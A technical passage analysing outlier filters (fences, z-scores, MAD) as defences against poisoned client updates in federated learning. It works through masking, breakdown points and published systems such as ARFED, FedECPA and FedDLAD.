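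The multiplier is about 2.1 for 1,000 clients but only 0.95 for ten, which makes the fences narrower than Tukey's, whose multiplier is 1.5. With ten clients, the target of half a false positive per round is doubtful because it relies on a relation between quartiles and standard deviation that holds for large samples. Walker and Chakraborti's simulations give 0.42 false positives per round of ten even with Tukey's wider fences. The adjustment therefore makes more sense for rounds of hundreds of phones than for ten hospitals.

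Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot*, provide software that lets the user limit the expected number of false positives, the probability of any false positive, or the share of flagged values that are false positives. The second option seems right for a small federation where every exclusion matters, while a server with thousands of phones can accept a few wrongful removals. All these variants still estimate the normal range from the quartiles, so they are unreliable when the quartiles are.

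Skewed scores raise the false-positive rate further. Losses and distances cannot fall below zero but can be very large, so their distributions often have a long upper tail, but the fences extend equally far on both sides. Walker and Chakraborti give the example of a squared normal variable, for which 7.6% of values lie beyond the upper fence. Adding clients barely lowers the rate, which is about 8% in samples of 10 and 7.5% in samples of 1,000. Their correction stretches the fence on the longer side. It cuts the rate to under 2% in samples of 1,000, but in normal samples of 10 it flags 6.9% of values instead of 4.2%. Taking the logarithm of the losses before computing the fences is a simpler option for a small round.

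### The largest possible z-score

The three-sigma rule misses the client at 55% because that client's own score inflates the standard deviation. Suppose nine honest clients have identical accuracies and the tenth, the attacker, is $D$ points lower. The mean is then $0.1D$ below the honest clients, so the attacker is $0.9D$ from the mean. The standard deviation is $0.316D$, so the z-score is −0.9/0.316, or −2.85, whatever the value of $D$. In the example, if the attacker's accuracy fell from 55% to zero, its z-score would move only from −2.82 to −2.84.

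Shiffler proved the general limit in *Maximum Z Scores and Outliers* (1988). Among $n$ values, no z-score can be larger in size than

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The largest possible z-score is 1.79 for 5 clients, 2.85 for 10, 3.02 for 11, 3.61 for 15 and 4.25 for 20. A three-sigma filter therefore cannot remove any client from a round of ten or fewer. With eleven clients it can remove one, but only if the other ten are almost identical. Some software divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation. The limit is then $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is exactly 3 for ten clients, so the filter still cannot remove a client whose z-score must exceed 3.

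*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) describes a search for failing disks among 600,000, arranged in groups of 14. Each disk's z-score compared its workload with that of its group, and no z-score in the dataset exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is $13/\sqrt{14}$, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14.

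Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 or 2 lets the test flag a single attacker among ten clients. Rousseeuw and Hubert show that a cut-off of 2.5 still fails with five values. They take five measurements of about 6.3 and misplace the decimal point in one, turning it into 63.1. Its z-score is only 1.79, the highest possible with five values, while its robust z-score is 1,277.5.

### What colluding clients do to the cut-off

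Now suppose two more clients join the attack, and the accuracies of 88 and 89 become 55:

55, 55, 55, 90, 90, 91, 91, 92, 92, 93

The first quartile is a quarter of the way from the third score to the fourth. These are now 55 and 90, so $Q_1$ falls to 63.75 and the IQR grows from 2.5 to 28. The lower fence drops to about 21.8, far below the three attackers' scores, so the filter keeps them. With Tukey's own quartile convention, the fence would be at −0.5, an impossible accuracy. The robust z-score is still −16 for each attacker because neither the median nor the MAD has changed.

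This is what statisticians call masking, where outliers distort the cut-off so much that it no longer excludes them. The table continues the example, with the least accurate honest client replaced at each step by an attacker scoring 55.

| Attackers among ten | z-score of each | Lower fence | Robust z-score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.82 | 85.5 | −16.0 |
| 2 | −1.89 | 85.5 | −16.0 |
| 3 | −1.45 | 21.8 | −16.0 |
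| 4 | −1.16 | −0.1 | −12.0 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Two attackers are enough to defeat a two-sigma rule. The fences fail at three and the robust z-score at five.

The decline in the z-score follows a general law. Suppose a share $p$ of the clients all have one score and the rest all have another, $D$ points higher. The mean is $(1-p)D$ above the attackers. A share $p$ of the scores lies $(1-p)D$ from the mean and a share $1-p$ lies $pD$ from it, so the variance is

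$$p\,(1-p)^2D^2 + (1-p)\,p^2D^2 = p(1-p)D^2.$$

Dividing the attackers' distance by the square root of this gives the size of their z-score:

$$|z| = \frac{(1-p)D}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,D} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This is the best case for the filter. Scatter among the honest clients, or among the attackers around the same average, adds to the variance and lowers the z-score. So for any set of scores, a share $p$ of the clients cannot all lie more than $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean on the same side.

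At $p = 10\%$ the limit is 3, and at 20% it is 2. A three-sigma rule therefore cannot flag every member of a colluding group that makes up 10% or more of the round, and a two-sigma rule cannot do so at 20% or more. For a cut-off of $c$, the critical share is $1/(1+c^2)$. Adding clients to the round does not help if the attackers' share stays the same.

Chamness and Traylor derived the corresponding formula for $k$ equal outliers among $n$ values with the sample standard deviation, $\sqrt{(n-1)(n-k)/(nk)}$, which is slightly smaller. Under this formula, a three-sigma rule can flag three colluders only in a round of at least 31 clients. Chamness and Traylor state that 55 values are enough for five outliers to reach a z-score of 4, but their formula gives 86.

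Pearson and Chandra Sekar described this weakness in 1936, in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and a Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*. The test they examined already adjusted its cut-off to the sample size, so that it wrongly rejected one value in every ten samples. It could never reject more than one value in a sample of ten, or more than two in a sample of 21, however extreme they were. If the two most extreme values were close together, it might reject neither. Chauvenet's criterion has the same weakness. Its cut-off of 1.96 for ten clients catches the single attacker at −2.82 but misses two attackers at −1.89.

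One remedy is to remove the worst client, recompute the mean and standard deviation, and test again, as Yao, Pan and colleagues (2023) do in *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning*. Repeating the test works when the attackers' scores differ. Suppose two attackers have accuracies of 10 and 80, the eight honest clients have accuracies from 89 to 93, and the cut-off is 2.5. At first the client at 80 has a z-score of −0.1, because the other attacker has pulled the mean down to 81.8. After the filter removes that attacker, the z-score of the client at 80 becomes −2.53, so the filter removes it too. If three attackers instead all have accuracies of 55, the first test flags no one and the procedure stops.

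The generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, which NIST describes, avoids this by removing extreme values before deciding how many are outliers. The user sets a maximum number of outliers $r$. The test removes the most extreme value $r$ times, recording its z-score each time, and compares each z-score with a critical value for that step. If step $k$ is the last at which the z-score exceeds the critical value, the test flags the first $k$ values removed. With $r = 3$, the three attackers at 55 produce z-scores of 1.45, 1.76 and 2.47. Only the last exceeds its critical value, about 2.13 at the 5% level, so the test flags all three. However, the operator must guess the maximum number of attackers in advance, and with $r = 2$ the test would find none.

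Replacing the mean with the median helps only slightly if the test still divides by the ordinary standard deviation. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) use this combination in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*. With a cut-off of 3, it raises the critical share from 10% to about 13%.

### Breakdown points and the widening before them

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of values an attacker must replace to push it arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is $1/n$, which is close to zero in a large round. The IQR has a breakdown point of 25%, because replacing a quarter of the values is enough to move a quartile arbitrarily far. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about 50%, the highest possible.

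In a small round, counting clients is safer than relying on percentages. With ten clients, the interpolated quartiles can withstand at most two attackers, and the median and MAD at most four. If six attackers all have the value 55, the median is also 55, and the robust z-score test flags the four honest clients rather than the attackers.

A breakdown point indicates when a statistic becomes useless, but attackers widen the cut-off well before that. Take a large round in which the honest scores are normally distributed and all the attackers have the same low score. The table gives the distance below the honest mean, in honest standard deviations, at which each rule begins to flag them:

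| Share of attackers | Three sigma | Fences at 1.5 IQR | Robust z-score, cut-off 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | Never | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 20% | Never | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 30% | Never | Never | 7.0 |
| 40% | Never | Never | 11.0 |

The fences widen because the attackers shift which honest clients define the quartiles. When 20% of the scores are malicious and low, $Q_1$ falls to roughly the honest clients' 6th percentile instead of their 25th. Up to a share of 20%, the fences are stricter than the robust z-score with this cut-off, so the MAD's advantage is at shares above 25%. If honest accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 40% of the clients could each be 16 points below the honest average and still pass the robust test, so a filter can give little protection even when the share of malicious clients is below its breakdown point.

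Attackers can also distort the cut-off so that it excludes honest clients, which Rousseeuw and Hubert call swamping. Suppose seven honest clients have accuracies of 85, 88, 89, 90, 92, 93 and 94. Their lower fence is 82.5, so they all pass. If three malicious clients join with accuracies of exactly 90, the quartiles move closer together, the lower fence rises to 85.9, and the filter removes the honest client at 85. The attackers pass because they are at the centre of the distribution, and they could reach that accuracy with backdoored models. The robust z-score of the client at 85 also moves, from −1.7 to −2.2, but stays within both of the usual cut-offs.

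### One-sided and two-sided tests

Fences and z-score tests flag both high and low values by default, but often only one direction indicates harm. In the original example the upper fence is 95.5, so a two-sided filter would remove an honest client with 96% accuracy because its model is unusually good. The server should normally test only for low values when the score is validation accuracy, and only for high values when it is loss. An implausibly high accuracy might mean that a client has obtained the validation data, but that is a reason to investigate the client rather than remove it automatically.

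With a symmetric distribution, a one-sided test halves the false-positive rate. The operator can instead keep the original rate and move the cut-off closer to the centre. For large normal samples, a one-sided cut-off at 2.78 standard deviations has the same 0.27% rate as the two-sided three-sigma rule, and a single fence at 1.32 IQR has the same 0.7% rate as the usual pair of fences at 1.5 IQR.

Distance from the global model is less clear-cut. A very large distance suggests an altered update, while a distance near zero suggests the client did no training. *ARFED* (Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit, 2021) uses both an upper and a lower cut-off. An operator concerned only with poisoning could drop the lower one.

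Masking also depends on which side of the mean the outliers fall. Pearson and Chandra Sekar showed that two outliers can both lie up to $\sqrt{n/2}$ standard deviations from the mean if they are on opposite sides, but only $\sqrt{(n-2)/2}$ if they are on the same side (dividing by $n$ when computing the standard deviation). For ten clients, these limits are 2.24 and 2.00. Poisoned models usually deviate in the same direction, towards lower accuracy, which makes them harder for a z-score test to detect.

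### When the MAD is zero

If more than half of the scores are identical, the median distance from the median is zero, and the robust z-score requires division by zero. This can easily happen with coarse scores. A validation set of 100 images allows only whole percentages, and with ten images per class, the accuracy on a class can take only eleven values. Consider these ten accuracies:

55, 89, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 91

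Because the MAD is zero, the calculation may stop with an error or give the clients at 55, 89 and 91 infinite scores, depending on the software. With infinite scores, the filter removes all three. The fences fail in the same way because both quartiles are 90, so the IQR is also zero. Oracle's documentation page *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns more generally that a MAD rule can be too aggressive towards values that are not very different from the rest.

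A common fallback replaces the MAD with the mean absolute distance from the median, multiplied by 1.2533 to match the standard deviation of normal data. This gives the client at 55 a z-score of −7.5 and leaves the clients at 89 and 91 close to zero. However, outliers inflate the mean, so masking returns. If $k$ of $n$ clients are attackers with the same low score and all the others are identical, each attacker's z-score has magnitude $n/(1.2533k)$. For ten clients, this is 8.0 with one attacker, 4.0 with two and 2.7 with three, the last of which is below the cut-off of 3.5.

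A better remedy is to set a minimum for the MAD, based on how precisely the server can measure a score. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error on 100 validation examples is 3 percentage points. With 3 points as the minimum, the client at 55 has a robust z-score of −11.7 and the client at 89 has −0.3. Two more attackers at 55 would not change the −11.7 score. The minimum also prevents the filter from removing clients over tiny differences late in training, when honest clients' accuracies may be nearly identical. In the original example, though, it would replace the MAD of 2.22 and loosen the cut-off from 82.7 to 80.0. A larger validation set would allow a lower minimum, which would loosen the cut-off less.

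## Interquartile-range filters in published systems

Interquartile-range fences are computed from one number per client, but a client returns a model with several layers and often more than 100,000 parameters. A designer therefore has to choose which numbers to test and how to treat a client that is an outlier on only some of them. ARFED tests the distance of each layer, while FedECPA and FedDLAD test individual parameters.

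### ARFED: one test for each layer

ARFED (Attack-Resistant Federated Averaging), by Isik-Polat and colleagues, adds a filter to FedAvg. Each round has five steps:

1. Every client trains the global model on its own data and returns its local model.
2. For each layer $l$, the server computes the Euclidean distance between the client's version of the layer and the global version from the start of the round, $d_{k,l} = \lVert w_{t+1}^k[l] - w_t[l] \rVert_2$.
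3. For each layer, the server finds the quartiles of all clients' distances and sets fences at 1.5 IQR.
4. The server excludes a client from the round if its distance is outside the fences in any layer.
5. FedAvg combines the complete models of the remaining clients.

Testing each layer separately can reveal changes that are hard to see in the distance for the whole model. Suppose honest clients' distances average 10 in a large layer, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 in a small layer, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The whole-model distance is about $\sqrt{101}$, or 10.05. If an attacker's distance is 10 in the large layer and 3 in the small one, its whole-model distance is about $\sqrt{109}$, or 10.4, which is within the ordinary scatter. But its distance in the small layer is 20 standard deviations above the honest average.

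Isik-Polat and colleagues exclude the whole client because the parameters of a neural network depend on one another. Rules such as the parameter-by-parameter median may take each parameter from a different client, combining values that were not trained together. ARFED also requires little computation. With 100 clients, the server computes 100 distances per layer, whereas Krum compares all 4,950 pairs of models.

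The main weakness of this score is that it ignores direction, as any measure of length does. If 20 of 100 clients reversed otherwise honest updates, the reversal would not make ARFED more likely to exclude them, and the model would move only about 60% as far in each round. The published tests do not include this attack.

### ARFED's results under attack

The experiments used 100 clients, 10% or 20% of them attackers, and every client took part in every round. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the non-IID tests, each client had examples of only two classes, or five for CIFAR-10. Isik-Polat and colleagues compared ARFED with plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards a set share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Unlike ARFED, the trimmed mean requires the attackers' share to be known in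 advance.

The attackers flipped labels, sent random numbers in place of trained parameters, or carried out a partial-knowledge attack. In the partial-knowledge attack, they first trained honestly and used their own models to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter. They then sent a value between $\mu - 4\sigma$ and $\mu - 3\sigma$ if training raised the parameter, or between $\mu + 3\sigma$ and $\mu + 4\sigma$ if training lowered it. In the coordinated version, all attackers sent the same values.

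The table gives the global model's accuracy (%) on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 20% coordinated attackers, as the lowest and highest values over the last ten rounds:

| Rule | Flipped labels | Random parameters | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.8–70.9 | 8.2–11.5 | 30.9–31.7 |
| Median | 54.5–54.9 | 71.8–72.0 | 38.6–38.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6–72.7 | 76.3–76.4 | 46.7–46.8 |
| ARFED | 76.8–76.9 | 77.5–77.6 | 77.3 |

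Plain averaging reached about 77.5% accuracy without an attack, so ARFED lost almost none. When labels were flipped, the median did worse than using no defence, mainly because it performs poorly on uneven data. It reached only about 64% even without an attack.

ARFED's largest advantage is against the partial-knowledge attack, but earlier researchers designed that attack for rules that treat each parameter separately. To see why it hurts those rules, suppose the 80 honest values of a parameter are normally distributed and the 20 attackers all send a value $3.5\sigma$ above the honest mean. Plain averaging shifts the parameter by $0.2 \times 3.5\sigma = 0.7\sigma$. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values from each end removes all the attackers, but it also removes the 20 lowest honest values, so the average of the remaining 60 is $0.42\sigma$ too high. The median becomes the honest clients' 62.5th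 percentile, which is $0.32\sigma$ too high. Accuracies on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data follow the same order, at about 50% for the mean, 62% for the trimmed mean and 66% for the median. ARFED reached 77% because it removed the attackers without discarding honest values at the other end.

The attack is also easy to detect by distance. A value $3.5\sigma$ from the mean is only moderately unusual for one parameter, but the attackers send such a value for every parameter. If honest values scatter around the current global value, an honest client's distance in a layer of $K$ parameters is about $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, and an attacker's is about $3.5\sigma\sqrt{K}$. Honest distances rarely vary by a factor of 3.5. Isik-Polat and colleagues did not test an attack designed against ARFED, which would keep each layer's distance inside the fences.

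Their test of different fence multipliers also suggests that the attackers were far outside the fences. Against the partial-knowledge attack, multipliers of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 gave almost the same accuracy. A multiplier of 0 excludes every client that falls outside the middle half of values in any layer, yet even that only made accuracy fluctuate between about 96% and 97% on non-IID data. The test therefore shows little about which multiplier would stop attackers close to the cut-off.

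Coordination made the attack much stronger. Undefended accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 31% when the attackers coordinated and about 66% when they acted independently, probably because each independent attacker opposes the direction in which its own data moved a parameter. That direction often differs between clients with different classes, so the attackers' changes partly cancel.

ARFED did not outperform other defenses in every test. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST, with 10% of clients independently sending random parameters, it reached 80.8–83.8% accuracy, compared with 84.2–86.0% for the trimmed mean. However, the trimmed mean had the advantage of being given the number of attackers.

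Isik-Polat and colleagues describe ARFED as making no assumptions, including about the proportion of clients that are attackers, but they leave determining the proportion it can tolerate to future work. That proportion can be at most 25%, the breakdown point of the quartiles, and their experiments went only up to 20%.

### FedECPA: fences around the parameters

Four years later, *FedECPA* (Olapojoye, Salman and colleagues, 2025) applied interquartile-range fences to the model parameters themselves. The system replaces the central server with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Clients upload their models to it, and a smart contract, a program those computers run, filters and averages the models. Every participant can read the uploads, so an attacker knows how many clients there are and what they sent.

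Olapojoye and colleagues assume that fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. The attackers train as usual and then multiply their parameters by a boosting factor, which ranged from 100 to 1,000 in the experiments. If a parameter is about 0.05 in honest models, an attacker using a factor of 1,000 sends about 50. Ten such attackers among 100 clients raise the mean to about 5, a hundred times the correct value.

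This is the easiest kind of attack to detect, since values hundreds of times larger than normal are far outside any reasonable fence. Attackers also don't need such large values, because when ten of 100 equal clients attack, multiplying their updates by ten is enough for full effect. Capping the length of each update would remove most of the effect of either version. The three-sigma rule, however, would miss even a factor of 1,000, because ten colluding clients among 100 mask one another.

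For the main MNIST test, 10 of 100 clients attacked in rounds 45 and 95. The table shows the global model's accuracy (%) during the second attack and five rounds later:

| Rule | IID, round 95 | IID, round 100 | Non-IID, round 95 | Non-IID, round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 93 | 11 | 29 |
| Multi-Krum | 93 | 94 | 18 | 51 |
| FedECPA | 98 | 98 | 89 | 89 |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached about 97% on IID data and 90% on non-IID data, so FedECPA prevented nearly all the damage. On IID CIFAR-10, with attacks in rounds 7 and 15, FedECPA finished at 61.3%, compared with about 58% for Multi-Krum, 13% for plain averaging and 62% without an attack. Olapojoye and colleagues describe the non-IID result for CIFAR-10 as close to the attack-free one but give no figure. They give the number of clients in the CIFAR-10 tests as 100 in one place and 20 in another.

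Multi-Krum's poor results are hard to explain. It ranks models by their distances to the others, so models multiplied by several hundred should come last. With ten attackers among 100, it should average a boosted model only if it keeps more than 90 models. Olapojoye and colleagues say only that it kept between one and all of the models. The uneven data may also have lowered its accuracy, because a rule that selects similar models can leave out clients with rare digits. The 38-point lead on non-IID MNIST is therefore weak evidence that fences are better than Multi-Krum.

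### How FedECPA decides that a client is an outlier

It is unclear how FedECPA uses fences on individual parameters to decide whether to exclude a client. According to the description, if a client's parameters fall outside the fences, the system treats the client as malicious and leaves its model out of the average. The MNIST model has 136,074 parameters. With 100 honest clients and normally distributed values, about 1% of values fall outside the fences by chance, so an honest client would be an outlier on more than 1,300 parameters on average. A rule that excluded clients for any outlying parameter would remove practically every client, and training would stop. This problem is much milder in ARFED because its CIFAR-10 model has only eight layers to test.

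Since FedECPA kept its accuracy, the program behind these results must have done something else. It may have discarded single values, required many outlying parameters, or reduced each model to one number. Other details do not establish which it did. Olapojoye and colleagues give the filter's complexity as $O(n \log n)$ for $n$ clients, with no term for the number of parameters, which would fit one number per client, but their security proof considers one parameter at a time.

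The blockchain measurements also point to a much smaller test, in which the smart contract probably processed only a small part of a model. The filter used about 3.2 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. That is 24 units per parameter for all clients together, while reading a single stored number on Ethereum normally uses at least 100.

The proof itself gives a useful bound. Suppose the honest values of one parameter are independent draws from a distribution with quantile function $Q$. For any $t$ between 0 and 0.25, the upper fence is no higher than

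$$Q(0.75+t) + 1.5\,\big(Q(0.75+t) - Q(0.25-t)\big)$$

with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-2nt^2}$. For 100 clients, normal data and $t = 0.2$, this puts the fence at most 6.6 standard deviations above the mean with a probability of 99.9%. Any boosted value above that is an outlier. But the proof calculates the quartiles from honest clients only, so it ignores how attackers widen the fences. It also gives no limit on how many honest values are outliers.

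FedECPA weakened as the attackers' share approached 20%. On IID data with more than 15% attackers, it lost about five percentage points more accuracy than Multi-Krum. Olapojoye and colleagues attribute this to malicious values no longer looking like outliers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with fences computed for each parameter over 100 clients, because 20 attackers are too few to move a quartile beyond the honest values. This discrepancy is another reason to doubt that the experiments used the rule as described.

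Olapojoye and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the filter and keep their poisoned parameters within the range of the honest ones. On IID data, FedECPA lost its advantage. It, plain averaging and Multi-Krum all stayed at around 90% accuracy in the attack rounds, so these attackers did much less damage than those using boosted models. On non-IID data, FedECPA seemed to resist the attack somewhat better than the other two.

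### FedDLAD: a second check on trusted clients

*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, IJCAI 2025) uses the IQR as the second stage of a defence against backdoors. Ding, Yang and Huang argue that when data are uneven, a single test accepts some malicious clients and excludes some honest ones. Their system has a separate stage for each kind of mistake.

The first stage computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models and applies the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF). COF measures the length of the chain of steps needed to link a model to its nearest neighbours. A model poorly connected to the rest gets a high score, and the server places its client in an untrusted group.

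In the IQR stage that follows, the server calculates the quartiles for each parameter over all clients in the round, including the untrusted ones, and sets fences at a multiple $\mu$ of the IQR. Ding and colleagues do not report the value of $\mu$. If a client's value for a parameter is outside the fences, the server reverses the sign of that value. The client stays in the round, and its other values do not change.

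Reversal has a much stronger effect than removal. Suppose eight honest clients send about +0.01 for a parameter and two attackers send +0.5. The plain mean is +0.108. Replacing the outlying values with zero gives +0.008, while reversing them gives −0.092, which moves the parameter away from the attackers' goal. Ding and colleagues compared these options and found that, with reversal, the backdoor worked on an average of 2.4% of triggered images across four datasets. Replacing outlying values with zero or with the median worked poorly on three of the datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoor still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

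But if only one honest client has data that require a large change to a parameter, reversal moves the parameter the wrong way. An attacker who knows the rule can also send the opposite of the value it wants. In the example, two attackers who want +0.5 could send −0.5, and the server would turn both values into +0.5. The rule doesn't check reversed values, so it doesn't limit their size. The first stage might catch such clients, but changing a few parameters barely affects the cosine distance between whole models. Ding and colleagues did not test this attack.

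The third stage, called Pardon, is meant to recover honest clients from the untrusted group. The server averages the trusted clients' corrected updates into a reference and computes each untrusted update's cosine similarity to it. It keeps the $n$ most similar updates, excluding any whose similarity isn't positive, and averages them, weighting each by its similarity. The final update combines this average with the reference in proportion to the number of clients behind each. With 20 trusted and 3 pardoned clients, the pardoned average has a weight of 3/23. Malicious clients can also be pardoned, because a backdoored update may be similar to honest ones in most respects.

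### What the IQR stage adds to FedDLAD

The experiments used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server selected half of the clients each round. The malicious clients added a small visual trigger to images of class 0 and relabelled them as class 5. Ding and colleagues measured the percentage of times the trigger worked on non-IID data as they added the stages one by one. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

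| Stages in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF | 96.3 | 85.6 | 50.0 |
| COF and IQR | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| COF, IQR and Pardon | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

On two of the three datasets, COF alone was about as bad as no defence. The IQR stage stopped most of the backdoors and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Pardon raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and had a mixed effect on the backdoor. With IID data the IQR stage was almost unnecessary, because COF alone kept the backdoor success rate at or below 0.5%.

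Ding and colleagues did not test the IQR stage on its own, so it is unclear whether COF contributes anything on non-IID data. The results support using IQR fences to correct single parameters, and the comparison with zeroing suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reversal. They don't show that fences are good at deciding which clients to exclude, because the IQR stage excludes no clients.

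Random selection sometimes pushes the attackers' share above what quartiles can withstand. When the server draws 25 clients from 50, of whom 10 are malicious, about one round in seven includes seven or more attackers. The backdoors still rarely worked, perhaps because the other rounds undid the damage. When Ding and colleagues raised the malicious share to 50% on IID CIFAR-10, the trigger worked only 8.6% of the time. Fences can hardly explain that result, so it was probably due mostly to COF.

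Ali, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Two-Step Approach for Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the IQR to sort models into obviously poisoned, obviously benign and ambiguous ones, then apply a z-score to the performance history of the ambiguous ones. They report no false positives on three benchmark datasets. Their method requires the server to recognise clients across rounds, unlike Pardon, which relies on similarity within a single round.

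### Gaps in the evidence

ARFED, FedECPA and FedDLAD were all tested on small-image datasets with ten classes, with 20 to 100 clients per round. None was tested on a federation of ten hospitals, where three colluding clients are enough to defeat the fences. In most of the tests, no more than 20% of clients were malicious, which is just under the quartiles' breakdown point.

The papers tested such different attacks that their results are not comparable. Only Ding and colleagues tested backdoors, and only Olapojoye and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the filter. ARFED's strong results against flipped labels and random parameters are therefore little evidence of how it would handle a backdoor that keeps every layer at an ordinary distance.

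None of the three papers compares fences with another cut-off on the same numbers, such as a robust z-score on ARFED's layer distances. ARFED's advantage over the median and trimmed mean may come from excluding whole clients, and FedDLAD's from reversing signs. The papers therefore offer no evidence that an operator who already computes layer distances should choose fences over a cut-off based on the median and MAD.

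## Z-score and three-sigma filters in published systems

Few published z-score filters use a cut-off of three standard deviations, even when their designers cite the three-sigma rule. Many of the experiments have ten clients per round, which is too few for that rule to remove any of them. The cut-offs that worked lie between 0.5 and about 2. The filters also differ in whether they measure from the mean or the median, and whether they divide by the standard deviation or the MAD.

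### A two-stage filter

Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out! Zero-Knowledge-Proof-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning*, object that many defences change the average in every round, although attacks are rare. Their server first looks for signs of an attack and filters only if it finds them:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and two references, the previous global model and the same client's model from the round before.
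2. If no similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the server averages all the models as usual. Otherwise it continues.
3. The server computes each model's Euclidean distance $d_i$ from the previous global model, and then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
4. It removes clients with $d_i > \mu + \lambda\sigma$ and averages the rest.

The cut is one-sided because a model close to the global one is unlikely to do harm. To save computation, the server compares only the second-to-last layer, which in one model has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters.

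Han and colleagues presented the filter again at a security workshop in February 2026, in *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning*, and named it CustodianFL. The current version of the 2023 paper also uses that name. The two papers are versions of one piece of work, with mostly the same authors and the same two stages, so their results don't count as independent confirmation. Both add zero-knowledge proofs, which let clients verify that the server ran the filter correctly.

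It is not entirely clear which clients the second stage can remove. In 2023 Han and colleagues wrote that the server removes only clients that fail both stages, but the 2026 algorithm applies the distance cut to every client once any client fails the similarity check. This puts more honest clients at risk of removal.

The similarity check detects only large changes in direction. If a client changes the model's parameters by adding a perpendicular vector $r$ times their length, the cosine similarity between the new and old models is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Han and colleagues found a $\gamma$ of 0.5 satisfactory, and the similarity drops below 0.5 only if $r$ is more than 1.7. Random parameters easily cause such a change, but a backdoor added to a nearly finished model probably doesn't. The check had a success rate of at least 93% in their tests, but they trained from scratch, and models change most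 in the early rounds.

The check also misses a model whose parameters are all multiplied by 100, as in the attacks on FedECPA, because multiplication leaves cosine similarity unchanged. The distance cut could catch that model, but the server applies the cut only if another client fails the check.

### The false-positive bound and its assumptions

The 2026 version includes a bound on the probability that the distance cut removes an honest client. If the distances follow a normal distribution, then

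$$P(d_i > \mu + \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

At $\lambda = 3$ the bound is 0.15%, close to the exact normal value of 0.135%, but it is much looser for smaller $\lambda$. The last column of the table gives Cantelli's bound, $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, which holds for any distribution.

| $\lambda$ | Bound | Exact value for normal distances | Limit for any distribution |
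|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.135% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 31% | 80% |

The difference between 0.15% and 10% depends entirely on the assumption that distances are normally distributed. In their proof, Han and colleagues treat the squared distance as a sum over $d$ parameters, which gives it a chi-squared distribution that is close to normal when $d$ is large. This step requires the parameters to vary independently and by the same amount. If they did, the distances over 7,936 parameters would have a standard deviation of only 0.8% of their mean, so all honest clients would be almost equally far from the global model. Real clients differ more, partly because a client with twice as much data takes twice as many training steps per pass, and its model usually moves further.

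Han and colleagues also appeal to the central limit theorem, which they consider reliable from about 30 clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages of many values, not to single values such as a client's distance. Adding clients improves the estimates of the mean and standard deviation but doesn't bring the distances any closer to a normal distribution. If honest distances followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, a cut at $\lambda = 3$ would remove 1.8% of honest clients, about twelve times the bound.

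### Why a cut-off of 0.5 worked

The experiments used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 by default. Han and colleagues chose it by testing six values from 0.5 to 3 with 40% of clients malicious. The lowest value gave the best results, and against attackers who sent random parameters it removed every malicious model and no honest one.

The limit on colluding groups largely explains this. When four of ten clients are malicious, they cannot all be more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the four settings from 1.5 to 3 could not have removed all of them. With the default of ten clients, a true three-sigma rule cannot remove anybody. The experiments therefore support a half-sigma rule, although Han and colleagues conclude that they confirm the three-sigma rule even with few clients.

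Such a strict cut can spare honest clients because the attackers inflate the standard deviation. Suppose the six honest clients all have about the same distance and the four attackers are $D$ further away. The mean is then $0.4D$ above the honest clients and the standard deviation is $0.52D$, so the cut is $0.66D$ above them. But if nobody is attacking, the same rule removes about three of ten honest clients. The similarity check is therefore essential, since a single client with unusual data can cause a false alarm that removes almost a third of the round's contributions.

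With one attacker among ten clients, the filter kept accuracy close to the attack-free level and did better than five other defences, including the trimmed mean and a version of Multi-Krum. Han and colleagues also tested it with 10 to 100 clients, 40% of them malicious, and reported that it still removed the attackers accurately. The attackers in that test sent random parameters, which are easy to detect by distance.

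### Measuring from the median

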